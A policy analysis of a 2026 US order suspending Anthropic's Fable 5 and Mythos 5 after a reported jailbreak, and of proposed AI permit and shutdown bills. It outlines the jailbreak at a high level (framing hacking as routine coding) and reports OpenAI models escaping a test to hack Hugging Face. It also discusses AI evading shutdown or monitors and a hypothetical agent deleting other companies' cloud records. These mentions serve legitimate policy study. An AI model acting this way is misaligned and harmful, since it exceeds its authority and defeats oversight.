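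### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had declined to sign an earlier version on May 21, and PBS reported that he was concerned a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models needed special attention. In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

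The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit, but an agency can still use a power it already has under another law. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so it gave Anthropic very little protection against what followed.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9, one week into the agencies' 60-day period and before the voluntary framework existed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them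 to block many requests that were probably harmless.

Anthropic said the US government had helped test those safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quoted a person close to the company as saying the government had also approved the release.

On June 10, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had also found a jailbreak, a way past some of the safeguards. Learning of Amazon's report led the government to issue the order.

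The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States without permanent residency, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying the order.

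American customers could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. It announced the suspension that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the shutdown took a matter of hours. A government can therefore stop a hosted model worldwide that quickly if it has jurisdiction over the company running the model and the company obeys.

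### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon."

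If this is right, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order but little time to act. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic that same Friday. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model in its statement.

Anthropic said that by the evening of June 12 it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique presented security work as routine programming and led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

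Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security, agreed with Anthropic. She read the report at the company's request and said she was not being paid for it. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she called the behavior "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense.

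The retests are strong evidence that this demonstration gave attackers very little, but they show less about what the same technique could have done with harder tasks. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the best human experts. Officials have some reason to worry that a jailbreak that works on an easy task will also work on a difficult one.

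A better test would apply the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other models can't. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities, but it gave detailed results only for the tasks in Amazon's report. Lutnick's department published no technical evidence when it issued the order.

It is therefore unclear whether the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right, attackers could use another model. The shutdown may have prevented some attacks if the government was right, but nobody has shown that anyone was planning one. People who defend computer systems also lost a tool. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

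### Eighteen days of negotiation

On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day, and on June 15 they went to the Commerce Department in person.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. They wanted answers by June 26.

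That day, Lutnick allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again without a license. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners, and cited "significant progress" in the talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that he did not mention Fable 5 in the letter.

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. This makes sense if it trusted the users on the list, since a jailbreak matters much less when every user is an approved defender. But Mythos 5 had only ever gone to selected partners, so it is harder to see why the American partners had to lose access for two weeks.

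The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, while customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce."

### The new safeguards

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

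Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% at a 99% blocking rate and about 10% at 99.9%. Anthropic's monitoring might catch someone who tries that often. The company also said that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

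The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. A regulator would need that number to decide whether to accept such a repair, because a filter can stop all attacks just by refusing every request.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing office, examined the safeguards from before and after the shutdown. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own specialists considered strong. They may still have thought that the jailbreak needed fixing.

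Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. These promises resemble permit conditions, but Anthropic said the wider standard it hoped to develop with the government would be voluntary.

### How export law reached a hosted model

An export control requires a company to get a license before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department runs the main American system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export."

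Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

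The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The House members asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that goes with it.

The main legal question is whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. The user types a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release.

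The department could reply that a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code.

Rozenshtein suggested another argument for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count as technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking harmless ones, such as help with a spreadsheet.

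In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The government's case was strongest for foreign employees who had access to the model weights. Rozenshtein noted that these employees might include researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Export law gave Anthropic far less procedural protection than California gives a robotaxi company. The department did not have to warn Anthropic or disclose its evidence. The letter mentioned a risk that foreign military intelligence could use the models but, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

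Under the department's general rules, a company can appeal to an under secretary within 45 days, but a restriction normally stays in force during the appeal and the company has no right to a hearing. The 2018 act also exempts these decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The letter invited Anthropic to apply for licenses, but this was an impractical way to restore access to a public chatbot. The department normally has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and Anthropic said Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

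On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing that access to a hosted model is not a release. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide the question.

### Was the order proportionate?

Several narrower measures were available, at least in principle.

| Measure | Who would lose access | Effect on the reported jailbreak |
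|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Nobody, though it blocks some harmless requests | Stops most attempts, but takes time to train |
| Sending all programming requests to an older model | Programmers, who would get weaker answers | Should stop nearly all attempts quickly |
| Blocking the countries named in the military-intelligence rule | Users in those countries | Little, because people can disguise their location |
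| Withdrawing only Fable 5 | All Fable 5 users | Stops it, and leaves Mythos 5 with its approved partners |
| The actual order | Everyone, for both models | Stops it |

Sending programming requests to an older model while Anthropic trained the classifier looks like the best choice. Students and hospitals could have kept using Fable 5 for other work, much as Waymo could still drive on city streets when it was banned from freeways. However, hacking requests do not always look like programming, so this restriction would have been less reliable than a freeway ban.

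The order's wording also suited its purpose poorly. A rule about foreign nationals does not stop an American criminal, and it treats a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence officer. The order stopped the jailbreak everywhere only because Anthropic could not check nationality. Otherwise, the jailbreak would have remained available to every American.

### A permit without conditions

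Waymo knew before November 2026 that California could restrict its permit if its cars created an imminent hazard, while Anthropic had no permit and no comparable standard to meet. Nobody had told Anthropic how many jailbreak attempts Fable 5 had to resist, or how much harm a successful jailbreak would have to allow before the government would act. When Anthropic launched the model, it said openly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

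A reported jailbreak is a weak trigger by itself, since every company's safeguards have some gap. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much they add to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how much work it takes to turn them into an attack
- how easily someone can find out about them

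Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, because rephrasing a request requires little specialist knowledge. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about, although the companies drafting it have an interest in setting a high threshold.

The conditions for lifting the order were just as unclear. An Axios report quoted by Willison (2026) described one option as ensuring that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, which the company considers impossible. The government eventually accepted a classifier aimed at one technique. Because the government had published no test beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met a standard or the two sides negotiated a deal.

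Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." That is the language of a licensing system, which an executive order had declined to create four weeks earlier. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that in his June 26 letter Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the license requirements "should circumstances change."

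The daily meetings partly replaced a hearing and produced a result faster than many hearings would have. But they depended on one company's access to senior officials, and Anthropic had reason to doubt that those officials were impartial. It had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the June order. These events don't prove that the order was retaliation, but an independent reviewer could have helped settle the question.

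### The argument over improvised licensing

In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, compares the episode to a drug ban in an imaginary country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company releases a powerful drug, a few patients go to the hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no regulation to a system that experts find incomprehensibly strict.

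Ball's main complaint was that nobody outside the dispute could evaluate what had happened. Outsiders did not know who had raised the concern, how serious the jailbreak was, or whether the government wanted a particular repair, a model with no faults, or an apology. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, the same day as Ball's essay, left most of these questions unanswered.

His comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic in one respect. The imaginary drug company skips a voluntary government review, whereas Anthropic says officials tested Fable 5 before its launch. If they did, the case for a formal process is even stronger, because cooperating with an informal one did not protect Anthropic.

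The best defense of the order is that the government could not safely wait. Loveless pointed out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, they had reason to stop access before settling the technical merits, because access could be restored in a few weeks but a stolen capability would be hard to take back.

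This is a good argument for a short emergency suspension, and California's rules and American aviation law are based on the same reasoning. It is a much weaker argument for omitting the reasons, the deadline and the independent review, since the government could have provided all three after the model was offline. Even a classified summary of the evidence and a decision within 14 days would have addressed much of the criticism without delaying the shutdown. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set the standards and the process, and several bills have since been introduced to do this.

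### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in its announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote more bluntly in a memo to staff, quoted by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis."

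Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI linked the arrangement to the June 2 executive order, although the framework in that order did not yet exist. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and developers. GPT-5.6 later became available to ordinary ChatGPT users.

The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the government was interested only in Anthropic. It was also a better way to manage an uncertain risk, because a limited release lets testers look for jailbreaks before millions of people depend on the model. But like the fleet cut that California negotiated with Cruise in 2023, it had the weakness of offering no published standard and no formal decision to challenge. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had an obvious reason to agree while Fable 5 was still offline.

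## Proposed permits and shutdown powers for AI models

Researchers proposed licenses for AI models three years before the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Most of the bills now before Congress would instead let a company release a model without permission and let the government stop it in an emergency.

### The research proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons for regulating the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, companies cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and the abilities can spread quickly. The paper proposed safety standards and considered two ways to enforce them. A supervisory authority could punish companies that broke the standards, or the government could require a license to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. A company would have to meet the standards to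 get and keep its license.

After release, the company would reassess the model's risks whenever significant new information emerged about what it could do, and adjust its safeguards accordingly. A model can become more dangerous without any change to its files, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. This is less of a concern for California's DMV, because passengers can't give a robotaxi new driving abilities.

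*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a fuller procedure, based mainly on how the FAA approves new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose training passes a large computing threshold:

1. Before training, the company gets the regulator's authorization, which covers the schedule, the expected abilities and the security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the company plans experiments to test each one.
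3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" stating the conditions of legal use, with instructions for keeping the model safe.

The deployment card would give a regulator something specific to enforce after release, much as the operational design domain does for driverless cars. But the proposal has 13 pages on the steps before release and only three on what follows.

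The paper's argument for approval before sale begins with a 1937 case in which an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died while the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the bottles. The comparison works best for open-weight models, because no regulator could collect the copies after release.

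*Certified Safe* also cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved. Regulators still needed the power to ground the planes after approving them for service.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposed a digital certificate that computers at hospitals, insurers and other organisations could check before letting an AI system run. Each certificate would cover one use in one jurisdiction, such as reading scans in an EU hospital, so suspending it would not affect the model's other uses.

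The system would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (how well it follows its intended goals and rules), effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. By default, a high-risk use would need every score to reach a set threshold. With a threshold of 65, a system scoring 90, 85, 80, 70 and 60 would fail, although its average is 77. This rule would stop a company from making up for a low human control score with high scores elsewhere.

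The paper defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so under its formula a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. Presumably the scale should run the other way. A harder problem is that nobody can reliably score a general-purpose model's alignment out of 100.

Each certificate would expire on a set date. The regulator could suspend or revoke it earlier if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or the thresholds rose. Suspension would be automatic if a score fell below its threshold. Insurers and infrastructure operators could also end the authorization. Automatic suspension would be fast, but a mistaken score could shut down a hospital's software without any official deciding to do so. The paper includes no hearing or procedure for reinstatement.

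### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. They did so days after OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a month after the order against Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

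The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to shut a system down, cut off all its users, or block a particular account or pattern of use.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident "has occurred":

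- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires harm. An agent that edited a log to hide a failed command might qualify, even if it hurt nobody. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should limit the secretary to a mild one in such a case.

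The bill is also too narrow in places. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," but the bill's text requires an incident to have already happened. If officials learned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could not use this power until an incident had occurred.

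The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing," and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that a test is no longer structured once the model attacks a real company, but a bill introduced days after the attack should clearly cover it. Another difficulty is that the bill defines covered companies by the technology they offer to outsiders, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

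An order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would have no expiry date, and the secretary would not have to state what would end it, so a company might have to guess, as Cruise did.

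Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would obey. A company with $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and could, in theory, pay the fine and keep disobeying. The government would then need to ask a court to enforce the order, which the bill allows.

### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a much more detailed procedure the same month. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk."

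The model must create a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending."

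The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a full written finding. Suppose the secretary issued a provisional order on February 1, 2027, and the company waited until the last day to ask for a hearing:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1 | Provisional order takes effect |
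| February 11 | Company asks for a hearing |
| March 13 | Deadline for the department's decision after the hearing |
| March 18 | Provisional order expires, unless a final order has replaced it |
| June 11 | A final order issued on March 13 expires, unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order, including a provisional one, would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The company could apply to have it lifted at any time, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Neither California's rules for driverless cars nor the EU's AI Act sets out as clearly how a company can resume operating.

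At the hearing, the department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than a preponderance of the evidence. That standard seems about right for a temporary order, but it is low for one the secretary could keep renewing.

The bill's main weakness is that, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, let the order expire and apparently never have to defend it in court. By comparison, the whole dispute over Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The bill does prevent the secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts.

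The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to rule out another order like the one in June. But the government could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. It could also argue that the danger fell short of catastrophic. The bill might then protect a company more from an order based on a grave danger than from one based on a lesser danger.

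An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, which closes the loophole that Pandit saw in the EU's powers. The secretary could also limit the order to certain users, purposes or means of access, so a school could keep using its chatbot if only a coding agent were faulty.

The only license the bill creates is for outside evaluators, so AI models themselves would not need a permit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an evaluator. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. An evaluator could lose its license if it approved models that proved too dangerous.

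### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that the bill would create a "duty of care." Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models.

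The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This is closer to a permit than either House bill is, because the company would have to meet a standard before anything went wrong and supply the evidence.

The role of the courts is less clear. Rozen described the draft as involving federal courts if the government wanted to block a model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, took this to mean that a company could challenge the government's decision in court. The model would stay available during the case if the government had to persuade a judge first, but it would be offline if the company had to sue afterwards. When these reports appeared, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much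 power the government should have.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let a federal judge in Washington suspend an AI model at the Commerce Department's request. The company confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its creator's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

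Requiring a judge's approval before a model is shut down would protect a company much more than the FRONTIER Act does, because the department would first have to convince someone outside the executive branch. This need not be slow, since federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases, sometimes before hearing the other side. But few judges know much about AI, and a judge with little time to review a classified warning may simply accept the department's account of the danger.

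### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

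A ban avoids having to stop a dangerous system after millions of people depend on it. It also makes the definition of the banned traits extremely important, because a system that met the definition could not earn permission by passing a test. Reason argued that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

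### Where the proposals stand

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had passed any of these proposals. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, shows that Lieu hoped Congress would pass the bill in 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House.

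The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Newsquawk (2026), relaying a report by the news site Punchbowl, said the three senators had been close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee has released a rival framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

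This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A dash in this table marks a point that public accounts of the proposal leave open.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic draft | Sanders–Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit or emergency power | Emergency power | Emergency power | Duty of care and power to block releases | Emergency power | Ban and pause |
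| Trigger | An incident, such as $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | Government judges the model unsafe | Nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act | Banned traits, without any incident |
| Standard of proof | None stated | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | — | — | — |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Government, with some role for courts | Federal judge | Congress, in advance |
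| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | — | — | — |
| Review | Secretary within 5 days of a petition; appeals court | Department hearing; court after a final order | Federal court | Judge decides before the suspension | — |
| Route back | None set out | Conditions in the order; answer within 14 days | — | — | — |

### An agent that causes $200 million in damage

Suppose a freight company asks a hosted AI agent to reduce its computing costs. The agent breaks into several other companies' cloud accounts and deletes their records, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries. The model and its developer are large enough to be covered by every proposal.

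Under the 2023 license, the developer would have to reassess the model and improve its safeguards, and could lose the license if it no longer met the safety standards. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would probably have broken a condition if the deployment card let agents use outside accounts only with the owner's permission. If the card didn't cover outside accounts, the regulator would have a weaker case.

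Saparning's certificate system could suspend the freight company's use of the agent the same day. It would not automatically suspend other customers' certificates, even if those customers used the same model for the same task. Certifying each use separately keeps the suspension narrow, but a regulator would have to notice when the same fault affected several certified uses.

The Kill Switch Act fits this case best. The incident caused more than $100 million in unintended damage, so the homeland security secretary could immediately order the developer to block agents from this kind of work. The secretary could also shut down the whole model, but that would be hard to call proportionate if blocking the agents was enough.

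The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to show a risk of greater losses, because the $200 million already lost is well below $1 billion. For example, the same agent might have access to accounts at 20 other freight companies, and a similar attack on all of them could cost $4 billion. The developer might reply that these would be 20 separate incidents of $200 million each. If one faulty update set off all 20 attacks, calling them a single incident seems fair. If they happened months apart for different reasons, the law would not apply, even though the total loss would be the same.

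Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to answer the same question before the model went offline. The Senate draft might not help if its blocking power applies only to new releases. The Sanders and Casar ban would apply to any model with one of the banned traits, regardless of the size of the loss.

The $1 billion threshold looks too high for a power that includes mild restrictions. California could not have acted against Cruise or Waymo under a rule requiring a risk to more than 50 people. A high threshold makes sense for shutting down a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but blocking one kind of agent for a week does far less harm and should require less justification.

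### Who would control the regulator?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large technology companies were using fears of human extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. A license can protect established companies, since they can afford lawyers and months of tests. Several contributors to the 2023 paper worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is awkward for supporters of licensing. *Certified Safe* also lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had publicly supported approval rules.

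The usual reply to concerns about small competitors is to regulate only the largest developers. Rep. Obernolte's office said the FRONTIER Act focuses on them, and the bill's evaluator requirement would exempt almost every start-up. This addresses those concerns fairly well, but it doesn't address the worry that the large companies will write the rules.

Consumer and AI-safety groups made that second objection in a letter to senators on September 16. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published the letter, which asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. Its signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

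Anthropic's draft illustrates the problem, because the company would be subject to the law it wrote. Its spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and consistent with its earlier framework. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic urged Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. The October draft would override some state laws, so critics can reasonably ask whether its high threshold for suspension is rigorous enough. Its proposal to let a judge decide still has merit, even if the company benefits.

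### Could officials use the power for political reasons?

Anthropic has argued in court that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment and procurement law when it labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. She wrote that the law did not support the "Orwellian notion" of branding a company a potential adversary for disagreeing with the government. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

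Those rulings concerned a different power from the June export order, but they show that a court can find serious fault with an official's claim about national security. A new shutdown power would give officials another way to punish a company they disliked, and a company might change its public views to avoid punishment.

The FRONTIER Act would partly guard against unequal treatment of companies by requiring the secretary to give reasons, send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with some redactions. This would make it easier to expose a secretary who suspended one company's model but ignored the same fault in a competitor's. Having a judge decide first, or allowing immediate court review of provisional orders, would be a stronger protection. The Kill Switch Act offers less protection than the FRONTIER Act, because its report to Congress has no deadline and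 the same secretary who issues an order decides whether to reconsider it.

### Who would do the testing?

*Certified Safe* treats the shortage of good tests as one of the main obstacles to approval rules. A regulator would have to list everything that could make a model unsafe, then find an experiment that reliably detects each problem. Stan reported that Klobuchar wants companies to work with government experts on testing. But the government would have to compete for those experts with the companies they are supposed to check.

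Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft rely partly on outside evaluators, who would bring more expertise but not necessarily more independence. Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator would still know that it might lose the next contract if its report was harsh. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee itself.

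The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a careless evaluator's license, but it would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more experts to take the work, but it would also remove much of their financial reason to be careful, leaving the risk of losing the license as the main source of discipline. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether there were enough evaluators and whether they were independent.

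### What would the public lose?

President Trump has remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Supporters of licensing also accept that it has drawbacks. Anderljung and colleagues warned that it could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

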